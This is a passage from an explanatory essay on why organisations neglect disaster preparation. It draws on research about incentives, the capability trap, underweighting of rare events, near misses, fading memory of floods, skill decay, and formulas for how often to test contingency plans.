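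Real managers can't choose the odds so freely, but one who cuts inspections and drills gains a little every year at the risk of a rare, larger loss. Garicano and Rayo discuss BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. The panel that later reviewed BP's refineries found that managers' performance contracts typically focused on short-term goals, and observed that a cut in inspections or maintenance may have no visible effect on safety for a long time. Garicano and Rayo also discuss AIG, an insurer that collected fees for guaranteeing bonds against default. In July 2007 its regulator judged the credit risk of that business moderate, partly because AIG had never lost money on the guarantees. The guarantees then brought AIG down in the financial crisis. Garicano and Rayo call such cases parables, since anyone can pick failures that suit a theory.

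They suggest that firms reclaim bonuses after later losses, or pay managers in shares that they must hold for years. If a manager stays four years and her bonuses remain at risk for another five, the chance that a disaster with a 1% annual probability affects her pay rises from 4% to about 9%. Kunreuther and Useem also recommend rewards tied to several years' performance, and mention stock options. Shares would probably work better than options, because an option holder loses nothing more once the share price falls below the option's purchase price for the shares. These schemes can only align the manager's interests with the owners', and the owners of the chemical works don't want to pay for the plan either.

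### Competitors who spend less

Suppose two firms sell the same chemical, and each spends 2% of its revenue on preparing for a disaster. Customers cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. If the first firm stops spending, it can cut its price by 1%, take orders from the second and keep the other 1% as profit. The second firm must then do the same or lose business. Once both have stopped, they have roughly the market shares they started with, and neither is prepared. Either might have preferred that both keep spending, but a firm that did so alone would have lost orders to its cheaper rival.

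Competition favours preparation when disruptions are frequent. If two payment companies each have an outage every year, the one that recovers in an hour will win customers from the one that needs two days. But if the disruption comes once in a century, faster recovery won't make up for a higher price in all the other years. Customers can change this by asking for proof of preparation, as a bank might by refusing to sign a contract until it has seen the results of a recovery test. A regulator can also change it by requiring the same spending from every firm.

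A disaster at one firm can also harm its careful rivals. After the Macondo blowout, the US government suspended deepwater drilling by other companies as well as BP, so even a rival with a perfect plan would have lost business. This weakens a firm's reason to prepare on its own, though it also encourages firms to prepare jointly. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell, whose spill plans were nearly identical to BP's, soon set up a joint company to keep equipment for capping a leaking well.

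### How urgent work crowds out prevention

A firm with sound incentives can still neglect its plans if everyone is too busy. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) studied why companies keep failing at improvements they know are worthwhile. They did more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries including chemicals, oil, cars, semiconductors and telecommunications, and found much the same pattern in almost every organisation.

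A team's output depends on the hours it works and on its capability, meaning how much it gets done in each hour. Reliable machines, trained people and clear procedures add to capability. It grows slowly when people spend time on improvement and declines when they stop. When the team falls short of its target, the manager can demand more work or invest in capability. More work brings results the same day, while investment takes months or years, sometimes fails, and takes people away from work that is already late.

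The operations team at the payment processor from the first section has 200 hours a week. Incidents and customer requests take 140, maintenance takes 40, and the contingency plan and its exercises take 20. The company then launches a new service that needs 40 hours a week for three months. To free those hours, the team stops work on the plan and its exercises and halves its maintenance. The launch succeeds, and for a while the cuts cause no obvious problems, because skipping an update rarely makes a server fail right away.

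By the end of the three months the servers are failing more often, and incidents take 160 hours a week. The team puts the remaining 40 hours into overdue maintenance, leaving none for the plan. When another launch arrives, the team takes the hours from maintenance again, and incidents increase further. Nobody has decided to abandon the plan, and everyone may still intend to return to it after the next deadline. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. The same loop can run the other way, since fewer breakdowns leave more time for maintenance, which prevents further breakdowns. But a team must first get through a period in which it delivers less.

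Managers often don't notice that pressure cuts into training and improvement, because it seems to work. Repenning and Sterman describe a department that needs six more productive hours a week from each person. Under pressure, staff find two hours by cutting breaks and four by cutting training and improvement. The manager sees only the six hours and concludes that people had been idle, so she overestimates the effect of pressure threefold. When performance drops months later, she applies more. Staff learn to hide their shortcuts, and engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

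Promoting people for fixing crises strengthens the habit of neglecting prevention. "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened" takes its title from an engineer at a car company, and a project leader elsewhere told Repenning and Sterman that he owed his rise to rescuing troubled projects. Managers remember who restored a failed system at 3 a.m., but an uneventful year looks the same to them whether an employee kept the backups in order or neglected them and was lucky.

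### What happened at DuPont and BP's Lima refinery

In 1991 the chemical company DuPont compared its maintenance with that of the best firms in its industry and found that it spent 10–30% more per dollar of plant value, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Its mechanics were busy repairing breakdowns, which left them less time to prevent more of them. A team led by Winston Ledet turned this cycle into a game in which employees ran an imaginary plant and saw costs rise before they fell. About 1,200 people had played it by the end of 1992.

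At plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%. At 23 comparable plants without the programme, the time between failures rose by 5% per doubling, and costs rose by 7%. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper, although the plants that adopted the programme may already have had keener managers. Companywide cost cuts later took staff away from the programme, much as the theory predicts.

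BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, which managers accepted because the game had prepared them for it. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 stopping the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do this for eight years. These figures come from industry conference papers and personal communication. BP also announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, though a buyer saved it in 1998, and the announcement may have changed people's behaviour as much as the game did.

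All these cases concern production, maintenance and product development, so applying them to contingency plans takes some care. A neglected pump eventually breaks, but nobody sees a neglected plan for a major explosion fail unless the explosion happens. The plan is therefore easy to cut when the loop begins, and nothing later prompts anyone to restore it. Plans for common incidents are different, because a team without clear procedures will spend longer on every incident and have less time to write those procedures.

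### What takes the time in practice

Product launches are the most obvious competitor to preparation because customers and executives know their dates. At one company that Repenning and Sterman studied, managers introduced a better product development process while starting many new projects. Engineers said they had no time to take the courses or learn the tools, and one hoped to work "someday" on a project that really used the process. A contingency exercise needs the same engineers, and usually no customer is waiting for it.

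Customer requests and routine incidents arrive every day, and someone will complain if staff ignore them. Putting off a plan update for a week to deal with one of them is nearly always sensible. But fifty such delays in a row leave the plan without an update for almost a year, and there may be no meeting at which anyone reviews the total delay.

Audits of areas such as payroll controls or data protection take time from the same few people who maintain the contingency plan. Auditors want evidence by a deadline and will report a missing file, so staff put off work on the plan if the audit doesn't cover it. Even if the audit does cover the plan, when the auditor only asks to see a copy, staff have reason to tidy the document and postpone the exercise that would test it.

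When staff leave, they take knowledge that the plan doesn't contain, such as why one valve is closed before another. Colleagues will tell a successor about her predecessor's urgent work in her first week, but they may not mention the plan. Turnover matters most when the plan has no clear owner. A plan for a data-centre fire involves the computing, legal, property and communications departments, and each can reasonably assume that another is maintaining it. Even a named owner will struggle if she can't require the other departments to send people to an exercise.

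### Which firms prepare

Surveys of which firms prepare fit several of these theories. In the British government's breaches survey, large firms were far more likely than micro businesses to have a formal incident-response plan. Shavell's model predicts this, because firms with more to lose take more care. But it would also happen if every plan had a fixed cost that large firms could more easily afford, or if large customers and regulators demanded plans from large firms. A better test would compare firms of the same size and trade whose owners stand to lose very different amounts.

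Kunreuther and Useem report that many of the executives they interviewed now spend more time on stress tests and imagining extreme events. They don't say how many firms do this, and executives talking to professors about disasters are likely to describe their better habits. Kunreuther and Useem also attribute much of the neglect of preparation to optimism and short-sightedness, which would lead people to under-prepare even if their incentives were sound.

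Banking offers a more direct test of whether it helps to give one person the job of watching for rare losses. Garicano and Rayo cite a 2013 study by Ellul and Yerramilli, who found that banks with stronger risk-management functions held fewer risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis and had a smaller share of bad loans. Cautious banks may be more likely both to hire a powerful risk officer and to avoid such securities, so the officers may account for only part of the difference.

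### When neglect is reasonable

Some neglect is rational, even for a company that cares about its neighbours. Suppose a firm can list 50 separate disasters, each with a 0.1% chance of happening in any year. Each plan then has about a 1% chance of being useful in the next ten years. At £100,000 each, 50 detailed plans would cost £5 million, and the disaster that does happen may not be on the list. But there is a 39% chance that at least one of the 50 will happen in that time, so the firm has good reason to spend on reserves that would help in nearly all of them, such as spare cash, spare equipment and experienced staff with some free time. Planners call these reserves slack, and a firm with plenty of it may do better than one with many plans and nobody free to carry them out.

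Short-term thinking also does less damage than its critics often suppose. The paper *Making the Numbers?* starts from evidence that markets often reward firms for giving up long-term investment to protect earnings. Its model treats capability as a stock with a critical threshold. A firm above the threshold can postpone investment to smooth its results with few lasting consequences, but the same decision can start an accelerating decline in a firm below it. Skipping one exercise in a difficult quarter is therefore probably reasonable for a well-staffed company, but may be disastrous for one whose engineers already spend every hour on breakdowns. The saving will look the same in both companies' accounts.

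The case for neglecting preparation fails when most of the harm falls on other people. The owners of the chemical works are rational to refuse to spend £1 million a year on the plan, but their neighbours lose £7 million a year as a result. The case also fails when the response needs something that money cannot buy in time. BP could hire almost anyone in 2010, but it could not buy a proven way to close the Macondo well. Once a fire has started, a hospital cannot train its staff to evacuate intensive care.

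Spare staff and equipment are also a weak substitute for a plan if the company doesn't keep them. They look like waste in a quiet quarter, so a company that cancels exercises under earnings pressure will tend to cut this spare capacity too. A manager who says her firm relies on general resilience should be able to show how many people she could release from their usual work tomorrow, and for how long.

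Many firms seem to neglect preparation without having weighed the costs. A firm that had weighed them would skip expensive plans for very unlikely events, keep the cheap and widely useful parts current, and know which plans it had chosen to do without. But in Deloitte's survey, far fewer companies had planned for a regulatory investigation than had recently been through one, so the neglected event was a fairly likely one. BP left a dead man's name in its plan for the Gulf, an error that a single phone call would have revealed. A firm that hasn't named a deputy who can order a shutdown is also unlikely to have weighed the costs, since naming one costs almost nothing and helps in most emergencies.

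## Why do warnings and past disasters stop having an effect?

Some firms neglect preparation even though they have written odds in a risk register or an insurer's report. Their managers have also gone years without a disaster, and that experience can outweigh the written figure. A near miss or a real disaster may change their minds, but often only for a few years.

### Reading the odds and experiencing them

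Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, and each click on a button drew one outcome from its gamble. They could click as often as they liked, free of charge, before choosing which gamble to play for real money at two cents a point. These are the results for four of the six pairs:

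| Choice | Chosen by students who read the odds | Chosen by students who sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of 3, over a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, over a certain 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, over a certain 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, over a 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

Students chose between a certain loss of three points, which resembles the cost of keeping a plan current, and a gamble that would lose 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss was the better choice. Most students who read the odds accepted the certain loss, but 72% of those who sampled outcomes took the gamble. Across all six pairs of options, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Students who read the odds chose as though rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who sampled chose as though rare outcomes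 were less likely.

One reason is that the samplers stopped early, typically after about 15 draws, or roughly seven per button. In 78% of cases, they saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. All 12 students who had seen the loss of 32 less often than expected chose to risk it, compared with 6 of the other 13.

Students also gave more weight to recent draws, which seldom include a rare event. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

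Suppose an event occurs in 5% of draws. The chance that ten draws all miss it is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. If 1,000 people each draw ten times:

- about 599 never see the event, and may conclude that it doesn't happen
- about 315 see it once, which suggests a probability of 10%, twice the true figure
- about 86 see it at least twice, which suggests 20% or more.

The average of these estimates is exactly right, because a few large overestimates offset many estimates of zero. But if each person runs a separate factory, 599 factories would be unprepared. A large board doesn't help much either, because ten directors who have watched the same company for ten years have all seen the same events. Over the same ten years, a trade association with 100 similar plants would have 1,000 plant-years to learn from, and could expect about ten events of a kind that strikes each plant once a century.

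Researchers disagree about how much of the underweighting of rare events is psychological. According to Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Fox and Hadar attributed it to sampling error, because people who never drew the rare outcome could hardly give it much weight. Barron and Ursino argue that the underweighting goes beyond this. Showing managers a longer record should solve most of the problem if Fox and Hadar are right, but if Barron and Ursino are right, managers may know the full record and still give rare disasters too little weight.

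### Near misses that feel like successes

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations learn little from near misses because they count them as successes. They asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The lucky manager's ratings were close to the successful one's. In another experiment, participants received data on failures, and one group also received a paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option, which Dillon and Tinsley attribute to people feeling safer.

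An invented example shows why this is a mistake. Engineers at a chemical works expect a valve to stick once in 20 years, and a stuck valve to cause a toxic release one time in 20, so they expect one release every 400 years. In the next two years the valve sticks five times, and each time an operator happens to notice. There was a 77% chance that all five events would end well (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), so the good outcomes are very weak evidence that the staff can cope, though their manager may take them as proof. She can learn much more from how often the valve stuck. If it keeps sticking 2.5 times a year, she should expect a release about every eight years, 50 times as often as the engineers assumed.

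A near miss can be good news if a safeguard worked as designed. But even a safeguard that fails one time in five has a 33% chance of working five times in a row.

People's response to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and were readier to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The decisions were hypothetical, so they are better evidence of how people interpret near misses than of how much a real rig operator would spend on precautions.

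### How long a flood is remembered

American homeowners decide each year whether to buy flood insurance, and a flood does not raise their premium. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, followed communities across the United States from 1990 to 2007. The number of policies per person was 8% higher in the year of a flood than in the year before, and the increase peaked at 9% a year later. It then shrank steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero.

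Residents should learn little from one more flood, because most communities already have decades of flood records and detailed public maps. Gallagher simulated homeowners who made full use of a 50-year record, and their beliefs did not follow the pattern of actual flood insurance purchases. A model that gave recent floods more weight fitted the purchases better. In a shorter article, Gallagher (2014) contrasts floods with a cluster of cancer cases, where people seem to have used the available information well. The cancer cases all occurred within three years, whereas the flood records covered several decades.

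Residents may have forgotten the flood, or they may have sold their houses to people who never experienced it. The evidence is mixed. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, but counties with high and low migration did not differ significantly. Companies have the same two problems. Reminders may help managers who have forgotten a disaster, but new managers need someone to tell them about it.

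*What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?*, which covers the state of Georgia from 1978 to 2010, also reports a rise in insurance after floods that faded after about three years. Most homeowners paid premiums 30–40% higher than their expected flood damage, so some who bought a policy in alarm may have had good reason to cancel it later.

### What organisations learn from failure

Organisations may remember disasters for longer than homeowners do, because they have archives, investigators and safety departments. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied how organisations in the space industry learn from failure, using data on more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that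 had not. After a year they retained 89% of the knowledge they had gained from failures, but 34% of what they had gained from successes.

These percentages come from a statistical model, not from tests of what the engineers remembered. If these rates stayed constant, an organisation would take about six years to lose half of what it learned from a failure, and about eight months to lose half of what it learned from a success.

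Desai illustrates the difference with two space shuttle flights, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). A piece of insulation broke off during a flight of Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to follow it up. When insulation broke off Columbia on a later flight, the shuttle was destroyed and its seven crew members died. The investigation recommended 29 changes. NASA could have learned much of this from the Atlantis flight, before Columbia was lost.

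The statistical evidence has a serious weakness. Researchers commonly predict whether an attempt will fail from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) tested this method, which they say Madsen and Desai used, on random data in which nobody learned anything. They generated 1,000 sets of 1,000 attempts, with each attempt having a 1% chance of failure. The method found statistically significant "learning" in far more than the 5% of cases expected by chance.

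The error comes from how the counts build up. Suppose an organisation has 150 successes before its first failure. Among the attempts with no earlier failure, only the last fails, when the count of successes is highest. The same is true of the attempts between the first failure and the second, and so on. In the method's results, successes therefore appear to make failure more likely. Since the true failure rate stays at 1% while both counts rise, the estimated effect of past failures has to offset this, so they appear to make failure less likely, which looks like learning.

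Bennett and Snyder then applied the usual method to American liver transplants, and it again seemed to show learning. In a simpler test, a patient's risk of dying within a day of surgery, normally just over 1%, was about 0.7 percentage points higher if the previous patient at the same centre had died within a day. They found no direct evidence of learning, but they do not claim to have refuted the earlier studies, some of which may have avoided the problem through their choice of controls.

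Transplants are also a poor guide to catastrophes. Centres performed their next operation nine days later on average, which left little time to investigate a death and retrain the staff. A major launch failure can stop flights for months while engineers look for the cause. It is still reasonable to think that organisations learn more from failures than from successes, but there is little reason to trust the 89% and 34% figures.

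### Swinging between safety and other goals

Even a thorough investigation may not have a lasting effect. The Space Review describes how, after the loss of a Delta rocket in 1986, special teams inspected the wiring of existing boosters, engineers tested how insulation wears, and the launch industry developed new tools and procedures to prevent damage. A similar failure happened twelve years later.

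In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) studied NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents. They concluded that a serious error makes an organisation focus more on safety and less on goals such as efficiency and innovation, but that this effect weakens over time and the other goals regain attention, which leads to further errors.

UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports on a study of 146 pharmaceutical companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as a withdrawal on safety grounds or a new boxed warning on the label. Afterwards these companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected with new clinical trials, but this extra caution later declined.

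In *Never Again… Until Next Time*, Polidoro calls complacency the most common cause of forgetting. After a long period without errors, things that once worried people start to seem normal or improbable. Staff turnover, reorganisation and new leaders also contribute, and people lose skills they do not practise.

Eight years is a short time to observe a cycle, and these errors were much more common than refinery explosions, since a third of the companies had one in that period. Patent applications are also only a rough measure of attention, because a company may file fewer if its scientists are busy answering the regulator's questions. Some decline in caution may be sensible, since a company cannot investigate the same error forever, but it risks also dropping the precautions that the investigation showed it needed.

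### Do laboratory gambles say much about boards?

A student playing for 64 cents is a poor model of a director deciding whether to pay for a second data centre, because directors have advisers, insurers and records from other companies, and they discuss decisions with one another. Hertwig and colleagues also classed any outcome with a probability of up to 20% as rare, so an event that happened to a company every five years would count as rare.

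Some of these differences make the problem worse for boards. The students could have drawn a hundred times without penalty, whereas a director gets one draw a year. Most directors have also both read the odds and experienced quiet years, and the quiet years can influence them more. In some repeated-choice experiments, people knew the odds and at first preferred a certain loss of one point to a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. After fewer than five rounds with feedback, they preferred the gamble. In some insurance experiments, however, participants weighed past outcomes much as a statistician would, without giving special weight to recent ones.

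The laboratory work is therefore most useful for explaining a pattern also seen outside the laboratory, as in the flood-insurance data. It cannot show how large the effect is in a boardroom, where pay and short careers also discourage preparation.

In *The Ostrich Paradox*, Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther list six biases that lead people to under-prepare: myopia, amnesia, optimism, inertia, simplification and herding. Simplification and herding add most to the account so far. Someone who simplifies may treat any probability below a certain level as zero, so a warning that the risk has doubled from 0.5% to 1% may make no difference. Herding means copying others. When competing companies all do nothing, each board may assume that the others have studied the risk.

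### Preparing for the last disaster

People can also overreact. Gallagher found that when a flood hit somewhere else in their television market, communities that had not flooded bought more insurance, with an increase about a third as large as in the flooded communities. The increase was just as large when the flooded place had a very different flood history from their own, so residents seem to have responded to the news without considering whether it applied to them.

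Kunreuther and Useem warn companies against fighting the "last war" by assuming that the next disruption will resemble the previous one. *Driven to Distraction* suggests that companies may do this because failures caused by human error attract a great deal of attention, leaving less for other risks. The paper hypothesises that after such a failure, human errors become less common while failures from other causes increase. For example, a chemical works that responded to an operator's mistake with months of retraining might postpone inspecting its pipes.

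Preparing for a repeat is often right, though, because the cause of the last disaster may still be there, as the wiring failures suggest. A useful test of a new precaution is whether it would also help in other emergencies. A deputy with the authority to order a shutdown would help in a fire, a flood or a cyberattack, while a larger stock of firefighting foam would help only in a fire.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

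The best evidence comes from a field experiment on weather insurance, reported in *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions?* (Cai and Song, 2015). Farmers played an insurance game with simulated disasters, which raised their purchases of real insurance by 46%. Their estimates of the risk did not explain the increase, which Cai and Song attribute to the experience itself. Telling farmers the probability of a disaster also had a strong effect, and when farmers received both treatments, the information mattered more than the game.

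This suggests that companies should give managers the actual odds as well as a vivid scenario. But the farmers were insuring their own crops, and a manager who would bear little of the loss has less reason to act on the same information. The flood data also suggest that any effect could fade.

Stating a risk over 30 years instead of one is cheaper still. Kunreuther and Useem recommend it but report no trial of it in companies. It is most likely to work on managers who treat small probabilities as zero. A fair presentation would state the costs over the same period. At the chemical works where a plan costs £1 million a year and saves £7.5 million a year on average, the 30-year figures are £30 million and £225 million. The longer period makes the risk easier to take seriously, but the ratio of savings to costs is the same, so the plan is no better an investment.

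Wharton's *Mastering Catastrophic Risk* suggests that after a near miss, a company should ask what it would have learned if the disaster had happened. Tinsley and colleagues' scenarios support this indirectly, since people were more careful when they saw how close the disaster had come. The question takes almost no effort to ask, but it probably won't influence a manager whose bonus depends on ignoring the answer.

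Companies can also make commitments while they still remember a disaster. Gallagher suggests flood policies that last several years or renew automatically, so that inertia would keep people insured. He did not test this, and he cautions that some homeowners may buy too much insurance after a flood. A board could similarly approve several years of spending on preparedness soon after an accident. Leaving the choice of scenarios open would reduce the risk of spending the whole budget on preparing for a repeat of that accident.

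## How does a finished plan go out of date, and how often should it be checked?

Even a good plan that a company commissions after a disaster starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished. People change jobs, engineers replace systems, and suppliers close or are sold. These changes rarely disrupt daily work, so people have little reason to think of the plan when they happen.

### What changes while a plan sits unused

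Ordinary staff turnover is enough to put most contact lists out of date. Suppose a plan names twelve people and each has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that all twelve are still there after a year is 0.85¹² ≈ 0.14, so the chance that at least one has left is 86%. That chance passes 50% after little more than four months. The true chance that the list is out of date after a year could be lower, because people often leave in groups, or higher, because some who stay change their job or phone number. Losing a press officer may not matter much, but at the payment processor from the first section, losing the only engineer able to isolate the ledger could stop the response altogether.

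Systems and suppliers change too. Suppose the processor moves its customer database to a cloud provider. Staff following the plan would still try to restore the database at the second data centre, which no longer has the equipment for it. The ledger has also grown, so a restoration that once took 17 hours now takes 25, against a target of 18. The firm that promised spare servers has a new owner, who has ended its emergency service. This can happen even when everyone does their own job well, because the engineers who move a database are seldom the people who update the plan.

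A reorganisation can move authority without anyone changing the plan. Suppose the power to stop all payments passes from the head of operations to a new head of risk. The plan still names the head of operations, and the night engineer may lose half an hour while the two managers work out who decides. An administrator tidying up old accounts may also remove the deputy's access to the payment controls because the deputy no longer needs it for his daily work, and the deputy may not find out until an emergency.

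Backup faults are especially easy to miss because the software can report success every night while copying the wrong folder, leaving out a database added last month, or encrypting the copies with a key that exists only on the server being backed up. Staff will discover such a fault only when they try to restore the data.

### How fast skills fade

People can also forget how to carry out a plan that is still correct. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who learned a task and then stopped practising it. It reports that performance fell by 0.1 standard deviations within a day and by 1.4 after more than a year. A standard deviation is a unit based on how much people's scores differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 1.4 means that the average person performs worse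 than about 92% of people did straight after training. The paper describes this as performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, which doesn't follow from the figure.

Skill loss did not grow steadily with time. It averaged about 1.0 standard deviations in studies with gaps of one to seven days, 0.65 with gaps of one to three months, and 1.3 with gaps of more than a year, though the last average rests on only three results. The studies used different tasks, so the averages don't show how one group's skills change over time. They are good evidence that unused skills fade, but they don't reliably show when a company should hold its next refresher.

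Performance on mental tasks declined more than on physical ones (1.15 standard deviations against 0.75), and accuracy declined about three times as much as speed. Responders who have not practised for a year may therefore act almost as quickly as before but make more mistakes. People also retained much more when the later test resembled their training, though only four results came from dissimilar conditions. This gives some support to practising with the real equipment and at the hours when an emergency might happen. All these findings warrant caution because 88% of the data came from laboratories.

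*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on far more research, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. So responders who train once a year could lose more than half of their gain in accuracy before the next session. The review covers procedures with a physical component, which would include closing valves in the right order but not deciding whether to close them.

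Resuscitation is a useful comparison because many health workers rarely do it but must do it well at once when it is needed. *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* describes a trial with 43 medical students in São Paulo who all held valid life-support certificates. Their median score was 60% before they practised on a simulator that gave feedback, and 95% afterwards. The certificates were weak evidence that the students could resuscitate someone competently, and a recent date on a plan's cover is similarly weak evidence that the plan works.

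Short, frequent practice seems to help more than an annual course. Moll, Riessen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training versus annual full-day training*, randomly assigned 35 ambulance staff to practise for 10–15 minutes every four weeks or to attend a single full day of training. After a year, the first group scored 4.7 out of 5 and the second 4.2. The gap was widest for skills such as teamwork and leadership (4.8 against 3.9), which a crisis team also needs. Frequent practice also took less time, about four or five hours over the year including a two-hour introduction. However, the first group had rehearsed the same scenario used in the final test, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

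Participants in the trial reported in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) practised CPR every one, three, six or twelve months. Those who practised monthly did best, according to *Advanced Clinical Neonatal Nursing Students' Transfer of Performance*. But *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of research on resuscitating children, finds no consensus on the best interval and warns that many participants may drop out of frequent sessions.

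A monthly schedule that suits chest-compression practice may not suit a crisis team, but a continuity manager could try the format with little effort. She might spend 15 minutes a month taking the head of operations and her deputy through a single decision, such as whether to stop all payments, and keep the longer exercises for whatever needs the whole team.

### A plan as standby equipment

As with a backup generator, people notice a fault in a contingency plan only when they test the plan or need it. Lecture notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university, describe the same problem in the automatic safety systems of process plants. Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate how much of the time such equipment is out of order, and it works for plans too if we accept some rough assumptions.

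Suppose serious faults appear in a plan at a constant average rate of λ per year, and a test every τ years finds and repairs them all. The chance that the plan is faulty t years after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). When λt is small, this is close to λt, so the chance rises in almost a straight line from zero just after one test to about λτ just before the next, and its average is about λτ/2. Lundteigen and Rausand derive this result for safety equipment in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* (PFD stands for "probability of failure on demand") and interpret it as the average share of time that the equipment is out of order.

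With one serious fault every two years on average (λ = 0.5) and a yearly test, the formula gives 25%. The formula overstates this share when λτ is large, so the table uses the exact version, 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ). The rate for the whole plan is invented. The rate for the contact list comes from its twelve names and 15% turnover, or almost two departures a year.

| Time between checks | Plan with λ = 0.5 a year: share of time faulty | List of twelve names: share of time at least one has left |
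|---|---|---|
| One month | 2% | 8% |
| Three months | 6% | 21% |
| One year | 21% | 56% |
| Two years | 37% | 75% |

If a company checks its contact list once a year, the list will contain at least one wrong entry more than half the time. Monthly checks reduce this to 8% of the time, and a colleague can do each check in an hour by ringing twelve numbers.

Yearly tests often suit equipment because its parts develop faults much less frequently than plans do. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component that develops 0.0175 hidden faults a year. With yearly tests, it would be out of order less than 1% of the time. A plan with λ = 0.5 develops faults almost 30 times as often, so yearly tests leave it broken for a fifth of the time.

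### The cheapest interval

Testing more often shortens the time that a plan is broken, but each test costs money. Let c be the cost of a test, p the average number of emergencies per year, and L the extra loss if the plan fails in one. Testing every τ years costs c/τ a year. Since the plan is broken for about λτ/2 of the time, it adds pL × λτ/2 to the average yearly loss. A longer interval lowers the first cost and raises the second, and their total is lowest where the two are equal:

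τ = √(2c/(λpL))

*New Approximate Solutions per Unit of Time for Periodically Checked Systems* (Rodrigues Dias, 2006) attributes the general form of this formula to Nakagawa and Yasui, who published it in 1979. Maintenance engineers weigh the same four quantities. In Bentley's *Calculating a Failure-Finding Interval for an RCM2 Analysis*, a help page for maintenance software, the user enters the cost of a test, the cost of a failure, how often the protective device breaks down, and how often the equipment it protects breaks down.

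Suppose a test costs $50,000, serious faults appear at a rate of 0.5 a year, an emergency has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a failed plan would add $500 million to the harm. All these figures are invented. The cheapest interval is √(100,000 / 2,500,000) = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. If the firm would bear only $20 million of that harm, because it has few assets, the same formula gives one year. (The exact version gives about 15 months.)

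| Average cost per year | Test every ten weeks | Test once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Extra harm borne by the firm | $10,000 | $43,000 |
| Extra harm borne by others | $232,000 | $1,022,000 |

For a firm like this one, a yearly test would be about right for its owners but much too rare for its neighbours. Compared with testing every ten weeks, it saves the firm about $167,000 a year and costs other people about $790,000. A yearly test is a common official minimum. The Missouri Office of Administration sets it for the state's contingency plans, and NIST's sample policy uses the same interval.

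### How far to trust the formula

Nobody knows p well for an event that may happen once a century, but the interval depends on the square root of p, which reduces the effect of a wrong estimate. If emergencies are four times as likely as the company believes, it will test half as often as it should, and its total cost will be about 25% above the minimum. Smaller errors hardly matter. In calculations by Rodrigues Dias, an interval about 14% too long raised the total cost by less than 1%. The formula is precise enough to choose between testing every ten weeks and testing once a year, but not between ten weeks and eleven.

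The fault rate is easier to estimate because a company can count the faults it finds. If it found six serious ones in its last four yearly reviews, λ is at least 1.5 a year, and higher if it missed any.

Faults that tests miss are a bigger problem for the formula. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* says that faults a test cannot reveal may stay hidden for a system's whole life, or until an emergency or a complete overhaul. Suppose a fifth of the faults in the λ = 0.5 plan are of this kind, so they appear at a rate of 0.1 a year. After ten years, the plan has a 63% chance of containing at least one, even if the company tests it every week. A different kind of test might find them, or the company could ask a new team to rewrite the plan from scratch every few years.

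The formula also assumes that staff repair each fault at once. Lundteigen and Rausand estimate the extra share of time out of order as roughly λ times the average repair time. With λ = 0.5 and three months to fix each fault, that comes to about 12% (0.5 × 0.25), compared with 5% for undiscovered faults with tests every ten weeks. A company in that position would gain more from fixing faults faster than from testing more often.

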